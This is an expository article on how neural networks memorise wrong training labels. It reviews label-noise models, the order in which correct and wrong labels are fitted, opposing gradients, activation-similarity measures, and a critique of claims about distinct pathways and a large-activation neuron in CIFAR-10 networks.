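# Whether Neural Networks Separate Correctly Labelled and Mislabelled Training Examples Internally, and How to Measure It

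## Wrong labels, memorisation and what counts as an internal signal

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on thousands of labelled pictures by adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Some of the labels are usually wrong, because annotators misread blurry pictures and shopping sites attach the wrong word to a coat. A network with enough adjustable numbers can learn the general rule from such a training set and still reproduce the individual mistakes. Researchers have studied whether the network's internal activity differs between correctly and wrongly labelled pictures and, if it does, whether separate parts of the network do the memorising. They have used half a dozen kinds of measurement, which do not all measure the same thing.

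### A frog labelled "ship"

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including frog, cat and ship. Of these, 50,000 are used for training and 10,000 for testing. The training set has 5,000 frogs. Suppose that 3,500 of them keep the label "frog" and the other 1,500 are given wrong labels, such as "cat" or "ship". *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) describes nearly the same experiment, and the largest network in that paper serves as an example here.

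A picture enters that network as 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. Six hidden layers follow, with 2,048 neurons in each of the first two, 1,024 in each of the next two and 512 in each of the last two. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A layer's activation for a picture is the vector of its neurons' outputs. The last hidden layer, also called the penultimate layer, turns each frog picture into a vector of 512 numbers. The output layer converts this vector into ten scores, one for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

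Training starts from random weights. For each picture, the program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the assigned label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. For each weight, gradient descent then calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and Kubo and colleagues trained this network for 100,000 epochs.

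*On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the ten output scores as the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one at the assigned label and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a frog is labelled "ship", and the network gives a probability of 0.95 for frog and 0.01 for ship. The gradient is −0.99 at ship and 0.95 at frog, so the next training step pushes the ship score strongly up and the frog score strongly down. The true label is not used in this calculation, so if the network comes to treat mislabelled frogs differently internally, the difference has to arise from the pictures, the assigned labels and the influence of all the other training examples.

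### Where the wrong labels come from

Experimenters usually create the wrong labels themselves. They take a dataset whose labels they trust, replace some of them, and keep a copy of the originals. Comparing each training example's original label with its assigned label then shows whether the example is mislabelled. Real-world datasets seldom include a true label for every example. In Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping photographs, the share of wrong labels can only be estimated, at 38%, because people have verified only a subset of them.

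Symmetric noise is the simplest way to add wrong labels. With K classes and a noise rate ε, each example keeps its label with probability 1 − ε and moves to each of the other classes with probability ε/(K − 1). At the 30% rate that Kubo and colleagues used, about 167 frogs receive each of the nine wrong labels. Class-dependent noise makes some wrong labels more likely than others, based on the example's class but not on the individual picture. *DivideMix* (2020), a well-known method for training on noisy labels, was tested with label changes such as deer to horse, cat to dog and dog to cat. Its experiments use at most 40% class-dependent noise because above 50% certain classes become indistinguishable even in theory.

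Human labelling errors differ from synthetic ones. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR-10 training set, with three workers labelling each picture. All three agreed on 60.27% of the pictures. Single workers were wrong on about 18%, and a majority vote left 9.03% of labels wrong. The researchers also made a set with 40.21% errors by choosing a wrong label wherever any worker had given one. To test whether errors depended on the picture, they sorted the images of each true class into five clusters by visual similarity and compared the clusters' error patterns. The patterns differed far more than they would if errors depended only on the true class (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). Networks also fitted the human errors more readily than synthetic ones. Ordinary training on the 40% set gave a test accuracy of 77.69%,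 nine points lower than training on synthetic labels with the same class-to-class error rates.

Under symmetric or class-dependent noise, chance decides which frogs get a wrong label, so the correctly labelled and mislabelled frogs are random samples from one population. In a network with random weights, the average activations of the two groups differ only by sampling error, and any larger gap that appears later must come from training on the labels. There is no such baseline for human noise, because the frogs that people call "cat" are presumably the odd-looking ones, and a network could separate them from the rest without having used any wrong labels. Most experiments on internal signals use synthetic noise, which makes them easier to interpret but less representative of real datasets. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses a noise model in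 which the chance of an error depends on the input as well as the class.

"Symmetric noise" also has two meanings, as *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) points out. Some experimenters draw the new label only from the wrong classes. Others draw it from all the classes, so a relabelled frog can still be labelled "frog". With a noise rate of ε and K classes, the share of labels that are wrong under the second convention is ε(K − 1)/K, so a nominal 30% on CIFAR-10 is really 27%. If a study then counts every relabelled example as noisy, a tenth of that group is correctly labelled, and the gap between the group averages shrinks by a tenth. With two classes, half the group is correctly labelled and the gap halves. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses a mathematical model in which a random label is right half the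 time, and it measures memorisation error over the whole randomised subset, including labels that are correct by chance. This suits the paper's question, which is about unpredictable labels, but a comparison of right with wrong labels would need to remove the correct ones from that subset.

### Three accuracies

Overall training accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a network has memorised wrong labels. If 30% of labels are wrong, a network that recognises every object and ignores every wrong label scores 70%, but a mediocre network that has memorised some of the wrong labels might score the same. Experimenters therefore measure accuracy separately on correctly labelled and mislabelled examples.

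Accuracy on correctly labelled examples is the share for which the network outputs the given label. Mislabelled examples have two accuracies, one for the assigned label and one for the true label. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, write M for the share of mislabelled examples on which the network outputs the assigned label and R for the share on which it outputs the true one. For a frog labelled "ship", an output of "ship" counts towards M, "frog" counts towards R, and "truck" counts towards neither. M and R add up to at most one, so a network that has fitted all its wrong labels has an R of zero, however well it recognises frogs in new photographs.

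M can be above zero by chance alone. An untrained network that guesses among ten classes matches about 10% of the wrong labels. A network that classifies 91% of each class correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine classes still matches about 1%. Baygorrea and Gomes calculate this chance level, M_chance, from how often the network outputs each class for each true class, and correct for it with (M − M_chance)/(1 − M_chance).

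From here on, memorisation means that the network outputs the wrong label assigned to a mislabelled training example. The word is also used, among other things, for language models reproducing long passages of their training text, and for cases where an attacker can sometimes work out whether a given record was in the training set. Harutyunyan treats fitting wrong labels as the simplest form of memorisation, and in this form one can calculate how much the network must have stored. If a label was chosen at random, it can't be inferred from the image, so a network that outputs it anyway must hold information about it in its weights. Harutyunyan uses this to derive a lower bound on the share of training labels the network gets wrong. Suppose each label in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, is changed with probability 0.8 to a random wrong digit. If the weights hold no information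 about the labels beyond what can be inferred from the images, the network must get at least 80% of the training labels wrong on average. With one bit of such information per example, this minimum falls to 40.5%. The bound applies to the weights as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the information is concentrated in a few neurons or spread across all of them.

### Fitting everything, and what happens to test error

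*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) is still the standard reference on how much a network can memorise. Zhang and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained ordinary networks with the usual settings. A small version of Google's Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance level. The same network trained on the true labels scored 85.75% on the test set. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in a thousand categories, the full-size Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every level of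 corruption, and test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels.

Capacity alone therefore cannot explain why networks do well on new pictures, since the same network can fit nonsense. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as the puzzle to solve. It also follows that a network that fits wrong labels perfectly may perform anywhere from uselessly to well on new data, which bears more directly on internal signals.

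In double descent, test error falls, rises, and falls again as training goes on or as the model grows. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) recounts that when model size varies, the peak is near the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit its whole training set, and that more label noise makes the peak higher. Kubo and colleagues saw double descent over epochs only in the largest of their three networks.

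Benign overfitting means good accuracy on new data despite a near-perfect fit to wrong training labels, but theorists define it more strictly. In the two-class setting of *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), overfitting is benign if test error against the true labels approaches zero, catastrophic if it approaches one half, and "tempered" if it settles in between. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) put deep networks used in practice in the tempered class. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová later got a more favourable result on a different question, whether stopping training earlier would have been better. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 pictures, 1,400 of which were automobiles with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at cats and dogs as they fitted the automobiles. Larger, deeper convolutional networks had their best test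 results after fitting every random label.

### What "separation" can mean

Cosine similarity, probes and AUC recur in studies of whether networks separate correctly labelled and mislabelled examples internally. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two activation vectors, a and b, and ignores their lengths. It is a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It cannot fall below 0 where neurons never output negative numbers, as in the specimen network. A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that an experimenter trains on a layer's activations to predict some property, such as the true label. An accurate probe shows that the property can be read from that layer, though the network may not use it. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, fitted probes to the same layers at many epochs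 to follow how the activations changed. AUC measures how well a score ranks training examples by how suspicious their labels are. It is the probability that a random mislabelled example gets a more suspicious score than a random correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A researcher may report that correctly labelled and mislabelled frogs separate inside a network. This could mean that the activations of the two groups differ on average, that an individual mislabelled frog can be identified from its activation, or that different parts of the network process the two groups. People easily move from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

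Suppose a neuron's output varies from frog to frog with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 0.2 higher for the 1,500 mislabelled frogs than for the 3,500 correctly labelled ones. With groups this large, the difference is more than six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the neuron is barely useful for detecting individual mislabelled frogs, with an AUC of about 0.56 if the outputs are normally distributed. Mislabelled frogs can also be easy to detect individually when the averages don't differ. They carry nine different wrong labels, and if training pushes the "cat" frogs one way and the "ship" frogs another, the shifts may cancel in the average even though each mislabelled frog is far from the correctly labelled ones.

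The ten output scores are weighted sums of the penultimate activations, so if a network outputs "ship" for one set of frogs and "frog" for another, the average penultimate activations of the two sets must differ. A gap there is therefore expected after memorisation, though its size, the epoch at which it appears or how many layers back it extends might be informative. Detecting mislabelled examples is also harder than making this comparison, which requires knowing which pictures really show frogs. Someone looking for errors in a real dataset has only the pictures, the assigned labels and whatever the network computes from them.

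A low cosine similarity between average activations does not show that separate parts of the network handle correctly labelled and mislabelled examples. Imagine a layer of two neurons that responds to correctly labelled frogs with (3, 1) and to mislabelled ones with (1, 3). The cosine similarity is 0.6, a wide separation by most standards, yet both neurons are active for both groups. Kubo and colleagues infer "distinct pathways" from separated averages, then go on to describe a scenario in which "a small subnetwork learns the important overall patterns" while the rest of the network overfits the wrong labels. That may be true, but establishing it requires removing or altering parts of the network and checking whether it stops reproducing the wrong labels while still predicting the right ones. Maini and colleagues (2023), whose results Sharon and Dar summarise, did work of this kind, retraining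 single layers and searching for the neurons critical to a memorised label.

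## The order in which networks fit correct and wrong labels

Early in training, a network gives much the same output for every frog picture because it has not yet learned features that distinguish them. A weight change that reduces the loss on one frog picture therefore changes the output for all of them, so the combined effect of all the frog pictures determines what the network learns first. Each picture's gradient at the output scores is its predicted probabilities minus its assigned label. The average gradient for the frog pictures is therefore their average predicted probabilities minus their average label.

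With 30% symmetric noise, that average label is 0.7 for frog and about 0.033 for each other class. If an untrained network gives every class a probability of 0.1, the average gradient is −0.6 for frog and 0.067 for each other class. Gradient descent moves the scores the opposite way, so the frog score rises and the other nine fall, for mislabelled frogs as well as correctly labelled ones. At 80% noise, only one frog in five keeps its label, but the average label is still 0.2 for frog and 0.089 for each other class. The gradient is then −0.1 for frog and 0.011 for each other class, a sixth as large as at 30% noise. With no wrong labels, it would be −0.9 and 0.1. The direction is the same in all three cases. Symmetric noise at rate ε with K classes multiplies the initial gradient by 1 − εK/(K − 1), which reaches zero at 90% noise when there are ten classes.

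When more than 90% of labels are wrong, "frog" is the least common label among frogs, and early training pushes the network away from the correct label instead of toward it. Baygorrea and Gomes tested the extreme case on MNIST by replacing every training label with a wrong one. Test accuracy ended at 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned to avoid the true class.

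The average label also determines where this first phase of learning ends. As long as the network gives the same output for all frogs, its loss at 30% noise is lowest when it predicts 0.7 for frog and 0.033 for each other class, so it classifies every frog as a frog. It can lower the loss further only by responding to details specific to individual pictures, which is how it memorises the wrong labels.

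### When memorisation begins

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels changed at random. The network first predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled pictures, and later predicted their wrong labels. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes the same order in models trained on reasoning tasks.

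In November 2026 Baygorrea and Gomes reported exactly when a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons fitted correct and wrong labels. They trained it on MNIST for 200 epochs in batches of 256 images, with ten runs at each rate of label noise. At epoch 5 the network output the true class for most of the mislabelled digits and the wrong assigned label for at most 3% of the mislabelled digits.

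| Noise rate | Mislabelled digits predicted as their true class at epoch 5 | Epoch at which 10% were memorised | Epoch at which 50% were memorised | Epoch at which 90% were memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 |
| 40% | 95.7% | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 |
| 60% | 93.8% | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| 80% | 82.8% | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 |

Memorisation starts at about the same epoch whatever the noise rate, but takes longer to finish when there are more wrong labels. The slightly early start at 80% noise is mostly due to chance agreement, and correcting for this moves the start from epoch 10.3 to 11.9. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorisation had properly started. By epoch 200, it had fallen from 97.3% to 85.5% at the lowest noise rate and from 86.3% to 20.0% at the highest.

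For some mislabelled digits, the network's prediction passes through other classes as it moves from the true class to the assigned one. At 80% noise, the network predicted neither class for 36% of the mislabelled digits around epoch 16, and for 3% by the end of training.

The chance correction matters much more when wrong labels follow a pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes also tried pair-flip noise, in which every wrong label is the next digit up, so a mislabelled 3 is always labelled "4". At a 40% noise rate, 60% of 3s are labelled "3" and 40% are labelled "4". After one epoch, the network classified some 3s as "4" whether or not they were mislabelled. Its predictions matched 21.0% of the wrong labels, when 19.4% would have matched by chance. The 10% mark falls at epoch 1.8 on the uncorrected measure and at epoch 6.9 on the corrected one.

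Liu and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, can fit correct labels before wrong ones. Their model has two classes of points, scattered around the centres v and −v in a space of p dimensions. Each of the n training labels is replaced, with probability Δ, by the result of a coin toss. Each example contributes its input vector to the gradient, multiplied by its residual, which is the predicted probability minus the label. The residuals start at about the same size and most labels are right, so the contributions add up to a push along v, which separates the true classes. As the classifier lines up with v, the residuals of correctly labelled examples shrink and those of mislabelled examples grow, until the gradient points mostly in directions perpendicular to v. If the scatter is small enough and p lies between (1 − Δ/2)n and n, there are enough of these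 directions for the classifier to eventually fit every wrong label, with probability approaching one as n and p grow. The order in which a deep network fits correct and wrong labels is therefore not, by itself, evidence that separate parts of the network fit them.

Liu and colleagues also altered the residuals by adding a term to the loss that rewards agreement with the network's own earlier outputs, which mostly favour the true class. The term cancels much of the residual for mislabelled pictures and maintains the gradient from correctly labelled ones, which would otherwise fade. A ResNet-34 trained with this term did not go on to memorise the wrong labels, which supports the view that the growing residuals of mislabelled examples drive memorisation.

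### Two gradients that nearly cancel

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, measured how strongly correctly labelled and mislabelled examples each affect the weights. They trained ResNet-9, a smaller relative of ResNet-34, for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. For each layer and epoch, they computed one gradient from all the correctly labelled examples and another from all the mislabelled ones. In epochs 15 to 20, the two gradients had about the same norm (length), although there were nine times as many correctly labelled examples. No layer received a markedly larger gradient from the mislabelled examples. The network learned the wrong labels between epochs 10 and 30, and for most of that time the cosine similarity between the two groups' average gradients was below −0.75 in every layer.

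The equal norms follow from the residuals. With 10% noise, a network that treats all frogs alike settles on a probability of 0.9 for frog. At the frog score, a correctly labelled frog then has a residual of −0.1 and a mislabelled one has 0.9. Correctly labelled frogs are 90% of the total, so they contribute 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09 to the mean residual, while the mislabelled 10% contribute 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The other nine scores balance in the same way. Maini and colleagues remark that the gradients of mislabelled examples are about ten times larger, and this calculation gives a ratio of nine. At a noise rate of ε the ratio would be (1 − ε)/ε, which falls to one when half the labels are wrong.

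The total gradient is the sum of the two groups' gradients. Where it is close to zero, the two gradients must be almost equal in size and opposite in direction in every layer. One would therefore expect this near-match in any network that has learned the general rule and is making slow progress on the exceptions.

A cosine similarity below −0.75 between the gradients of the mislabelled and correctly labelled examples means that the two groups mostly push the same weights in opposite directions. If they acted on separate sets of weights, the similarity would be zero. Maini and colleagues caution that a figure for a whole layer may hide neurons where the two groups do not conflict, and they went on to test neurons by removing them. Opposed gradients also do not imply different activations. Two copies of one frog picture, labelled "frog" and "ship", produce identical activations, but their gradients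 differ because the assigned label enters the calculation at the output.

A network can learn wrong labels even when the gradient from the mislabelled examples mostly opposes the gradient from the correctly labelled ones. For a small step of gradient descent, the fall in each group's loss is proportional to the dot product of that group's gradient and the total gradient. If both groups' gradients have norm g and the cosine similarity between them is c, this dot product is g²(1 + c) for each group. At c = −0.75, both losses still fall, at a quarter of the rate that either group would achieve alone, and at c = −1 neither loss falls.

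Feng and Tu (2021), in *Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks*, had already seen such a standstill in a small network trained on 400 images of each MNIST digit. For the first ten epochs, the correctly labelled group had a much larger average gradient than the mislabelled group, and the loss on mislabelled digits rose slightly. From epoch 10 to about epoch 70, the two gradients were similar in strength, their cosine similarity was close to −1, and the losses hardly moved. The cosine similarity then became positive and both losses fell until about epoch 200, when the cosine similarity turned negative again. Feng and Tu therefore found aligned gradients while both losses were falling, the phase in which Maini and colleagues found opposed ones. It isn't clear why the results differ, because the experiments used different data, networks and training schedules, and Feng and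 Tu calculated one cosine similarity for all the weights rather than one per layer. The network can learn from both groups at any cosine similarity above −1, so positive alignment would speed up memorisation but isn't necessary for it.

### Signal and noise in the same filter

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) follows both kinds of learning inside individual weight vectors. Its mathematical model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input consists of two patches. One patch is the signal, yμ, which is the same for every member of a class, and the other is noise, a random vector ξᵢ unique to example i, like the background of a photograph. This noise is part of the input and is unrelated to the wrong labels. Fewer than half of the labels in each class are flipped at random.

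The network has filters, which are weight vectors applied to each patch in turn. Half of them add to the score for class +1 and half to the score for class −1. Gradient descent changes a filter only by adding multiples of μ and of the training examples' ξᵢ, so at any moment its weights are

w = w₀ + jγμ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

where w₀ is the random starting point and j is +1 or −1 depending on the class that the filter supports. The signal coefficient γ measures how much of the general rule the filter has learned. There is also a noise coefficient ρᵢ for each training example, which measures how far the filter has memorised that example's random patch.

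Correctly labelled examples increase γ and mislabelled ones reduce it, each in proportion to its residual. Other examples do not counteract changes in ρᵢ in this way, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so a change along one example's ξᵢ barely affects the others. Averaged over the filters, and up to a small error, the network's score in favour of the assigned label is γ + ρᵢ if the label is correct and ρᵢ − γ if it is wrong.

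In the first stage, γ grows larger than every ρᵢ. If γ is 2 and ρᵢ is 0.5, the score is 2.5 for a correctly labelled example and −1.5 for a mislabelled one, so the network assigns both to their true classes. In the second stage, the training loss approaches zero, which requires ρᵢ to exceed γ for a substantial share of the mislabelled examples. If ρᵢ reaches 3 for one of them while γ stays at 2, its score becomes +1 and the network outputs the wrong label. The network classifies correctly labelled examples correctly throughout. One filter can encode both the signal and the memorised patches, so the model does not require some neurons to learn the rule while others memorise.

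The theorem also gives a lower bound on the final test error, equal to half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates. This bound depends on an unusual test set, in which every input contains a random patch from the training data with fresh noise added, but the two stages do not. They appeared in a simulation that matched the theoretical model, with 100 examples and 10% of labels flipped, and in a standard image network trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes and automobiles with 20% flipped. In the image network, accuracy on the wrong labels first dropped and then climbed to 100%. The proof covers only a two-layer network with random label errors, and not human errors that depend on the picture.

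In *On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs* (2026), Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson studied the size and direction of first-layer weights in two-layer ReLU networks, whose hidden neurons never output negative numbers. In their analysis, label noise at first slows the growth of the weights but leaves their direction largely unchanged. This fits the frog calculation, where 30% noise shrank the initial gradient by a third without changing its direction. Later, the correctly labelled and mislabelled examples compete over both size and direction. On MNIST, this competition could reach an equilibrium before memorisation, and the network could then memorise the wrong labels without distorting its first-layer weights much. The hidden activations in a two-layer network depend only on the input and those weights, so memorising the wrong labels may change the activations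 little.

### Wrong labels first

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports the opposite order. Its main task is addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers form the training set, and a chosen share of these training pairs gets random wrong answers. The network has one hidden layer, and each number enters it as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 100 is close to 101. Training is full-batch, meaning that every weight update uses the whole training set.

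In the first epochs, accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with several optimisers (rules for turning gradients into weight updates), and in both small networks and ones large enough to fit every label. The gap was wider when fewer labels were wrong.

The averaging that helps with frogs gives the network almost no help here. If the first number is 100, each possible second number leads to a different sum, so the average label over all pairs that start with 100 is 1/113 for every answer, with or without noise. The network learns the rule for addition only long after it has fitted the whole training set. Early on, it memorises correct and wrong answers alike, though surprisingly it fits the wrong ones slightly earlier.

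Liu and Lu explain the lead with the same dot products as before, divided by the size of each group. If g_c and g_n are the summed gradients of the correct and wrong examples, the loss per example falls in proportion to

s_c = g_c·(g_c + g_n)/N_c for the correct examples and s_n = g_n·(g_c + g_n)/N_n for the wrong ones,

where N_c and N_n are the numbers of examples. At the start of training they found that g_c·g_n was negative but that both rates were positive. They argue that the smaller group can then get a larger push per example. Under small-batch training, they add, each batch contains different wrong examples, and a step that helps to memorise one batch's wrong labels is generally of no use for the next, so the lead should shrink or disappear.

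Group size can't be the whole explanation, though, because dividing by a smaller number also magnifies the negative term. Suppose there are 90 correct and 10 wrong examples, with squared gradient norms of 110 and 40 and a dot product of −20. The rates are 1 for the correct examples and 2 for the wrong ones. If the wrong examples' squared norm is 25, their rate drops to 0.5, below that of the correct examples. Liu and Lu do not derive why the wrong examples' gradient should be large enough to put them ahead.

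They also report the effect on MNIST, for a network with two hidden layers, again under full-batch training, where an epoch is a single weight update. With 5% of labels wrong, accuracy was 10.87% on the wrong labels and 2.86% on the correct ones after the first epoch, and 6.47% and 46.29% after the second. Results at 20% noise were almost identical. But chance would produce about the same accuracy on the wrong labels. Suppose the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, as the wrong answers were in the addition task, and the network takes no account of which digits are mislabelled. If it gets 2.86% of digits right, it should match (100% − 2.86%)/9 = 10.8% of the wrong labels by accident. At 46.29% right, it should match 6.0%. After the first epoch the network was worse than random guessing at recognising digits, and there is little sign that it had memorised anything.

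Chance cannot explain the result for modular addition, because accidental matches happen less than 1% of the time in that task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports a related example from the same task with 30% noise. With one setting of weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, a ReLU network first reached high accuracy on both correct and wrong labels, and its accuracy declined only later.

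"Clean first" therefore describes image classifiers trained in small batches well, but it doesn't hold for networks in general. These classifiers fit correct labels sooner because the pictures of a class share features that the network can learn quickly. When a network takes longer to find the rule than to memorise the individual answers, it no longer fits correct labels first. It may still have the rule in its weights by the end of training, as Liu and Lu showed by filtering the weights.

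## Comparing average activations of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples

The simplest way to look for memorisation inside a network is to average its activations separately for correctly labelled and mislabelled frogs, then check whether the two averages diverge during training. In January 2026, Kubo and colleagues reported this comparison for every hidden layer of three networks. The averages did diverge, and Kubo and colleagues concluded that the network processes the two kinds of example along distinct pathways. That conclusion is much less certain than the measurement, because a network without a separate pathway for mislabelled pictures can produce the same numbers.

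### Three networks and their loss curves

All three networks are fully connected, so each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. They were trained on CIFAR-10 with 30% symmetric label noise, in batches of 512 images. The layer counts in their names include the output layer.

| | MLP7 | MLP5 | MLP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in each hidden layer | 2,048, 2,048, 1,024, 1,024, 512, 512 | 2,048, 1,024, 512, 512 | 1,024, 512 |
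| Epochs of training | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Test loss once the network starts fitting wrong labels | rises, then falls from epoch 7,000 | does not rise | rises |
| Start of separation | about epoch 1,000 | about epoch 1,000 | about epoch 30,000 |
| Degree of separation near the output | strong | about as strong as in MLP7 | weak |

Kubo and colleagues computed the training loss separately for correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures, and found three phases in MLP7's training. *Analysis of learning process differences for clean and noisy labels* (Kubo and Iida, 2025) had already described these phases for a seven-layer network. Up to epoch 100, the network learns only the correct labels. From epoch 100 to 7,000, it also learns the wrong ones, and the test loss rises. From epoch 7,000 until training ends at epoch 100,000, the test loss falls again, although the network still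 fits the wrong labels.

Kubo and Iida suggested that the network's predictions improve again because it overfits the wrong labels. The three-network comparison counts against this as a full explanation. By the end of training, all three networks fitted both kinds of label about equally well, but only MLP7 had a second fall in test loss. That fall also began before MLP7 had reached its best fit.

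### How the comparison works

The measure for frogs in a given hidden layer is the cosine similarity between two average activations, one over the roughly 3,500 correctly labelled frog images in the training set and the other over the roughly 1,500 mislabelled ones. Both averages come from passing all 5,000 images through the network at the same point in training.

Kubo and colleagues calculated the same quantity for the other nine classes and averaged the ten results. They repeated this for each hidden layer at logarithmically spaced points in training, so the starting epochs in the table are approximate.

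Grouping by true class matters because it compares mislabelled frogs with correctly labelled frogs. Under symmetric noise, the two averages are almost identical before training, so their similarity starts close to 1. During training, the similarity fell in all three networks, most of all in the layers closest to the output. In each network, the fall began at about the epoch when the loss on the wrong labels started to drop steeply.

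This timing is expected, because memorisation requires a gap in the last hidden layer. The gap's spread across layers is more informative, since the wrong labels could in principle have affected only that layer.

Kubo and colleagues also compared the training examples with test images, which have no assigned label. At each epoch, they divided the test images into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. In MLP7 and MLP5, the average activations of correctly classified test images had a similarity of about 1 to those of correctly labelled training examples throughout training. They became less similar to those of mislabelled training examples, though not by as much as the activations of correctly labelled training examples did. The average activations of misclassified test images stayed close to those of mislabelled training examples and became less similar to those of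 correctly labelled ones. In MLP3, all these similarities stayed high.

The main evidence for distinct pathways is that the test images the network got wrong produced activations similar to those of the mislabelled training images, even though the network was not trained on the test images. The network may have processed both through the same wrong pathway.

### Neuron 1462

In the second hidden layer of MLP7, Kubo and colleagues found one neuron, number 1462 of 2,048, whose average output was far higher than that of the other neurons for all ten image classes. They called a neuron's activation a "large activation" if it was more than 10 times the root mean square of all the other activations in the layer. In MLP7, the large activation developed at around epoch 7,000, just as the test loss began to fall for the second time.

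They also checked whether the neuron responds to the true class or the assigned label. Its average output on the mislabelled pictures varied from class to class when they grouped the pictures by true class, but was nearly constant when they grouped them by assigned label. Any neuron that ignores the wrong labels would behave this way. The pictures labelled "ship", for example, are an even mixture of the nine other classes, and averaging over such mixtures makes the differences between labels a ninth as large as those between true classes. The result is therefore good evidence that neuron 1462 carries little or no information about the assigned label.

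Kubo and colleagues proposed an explanation of double descent based on these findings. In their account, the network first learns only the general rule, then starts to fit the wrong labels, and the signals for correctly labelled and mislabelled examples separate. Fitting every wrong label requires a large part of the network, so a large activation develops in an early layer and compresses the general pattern of the pictures into a small, sparse subnetwork. The large remaining part of the network can then fit the wrong labels in later layers without disturbing the rule, and the test loss falls again.

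The main evidence for the neuron's role in this scenario is its timing in MLP7. MLP5 and MLP3 also developed large activations, in their first and second layers, shortly before epoch 1,000,000. Neither had shown double descent when training stopped soon afterwards, but their test loss might have fallen with more training.

Similar neurons develop in networks trained without wrong labels. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found them in several kinds of network trained on ordinary image and text datasets. In a plain eight-layer fully connected network trained on MNIST, the large activations appeared in the first layer and faded in later ones. Kubo and colleagues similarly found them only in the first three layers. In a network with shortcut connections between layers, different classes produced large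 activations in different neurons.

Fahradyan and colleagues offer a different explanation of what these neurons do. A ReLU neuron switches on when its weighted sum rises above zero. A very large activation moves the weighted sums in the next layer away from zero, so a slight change to the picture no longer switches those neurons on or off. In their experiments, large activations appeared together with resistance to small input changes designed to cause errors.

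Fahradyan and colleagues also set the largest activations to zero. In a small image transformer (transformers also underlie most language models), zeroing the four largest reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, while zeroing four random ones only reduced it to 71.7%. Large activations can therefore matter a great deal to a network, which makes it plausible that neuron 1462 matters too. But the experiment doesn't show that large activations compress the general rule into a small subnetwork, and Fahradyan and colleagues say it is still unclear why networks develop them.

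### Separation without double descent

MLP5 fits the scenario least well. It separated correctly labelled and mislabelled examples about as strongly as MLP7 did, and from about the same epoch, but its test loss never fell a second time. Separation of this size is therefore not enough to produce double descent. Kubo and colleagues argue that it is still necessary, because MLP3 separated the examples only weakly and simply overfitted. That argument rests on one network, which was also shallower and narrower than the others, so its weak separation, depth or width might explain why it behaved differently.

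It is also unclear how much of the contrast between the networks would appear in new runs. The error bars on the similarity curves show variation between the ten classes, and the main text doesn't mention repeated training from different random weights. By comparison, Baygorrea and Gomes carried out 89 training runs on MNIST and planned in advance to check whether some of their results depended on the random seed. The broad fall in similarity would probably recur, since it appeared in all three networks. The claims that MLP7 shows double descent and MLP5 does not, and that a large activation appears just when the test loss turns, depend much more on the individual run.

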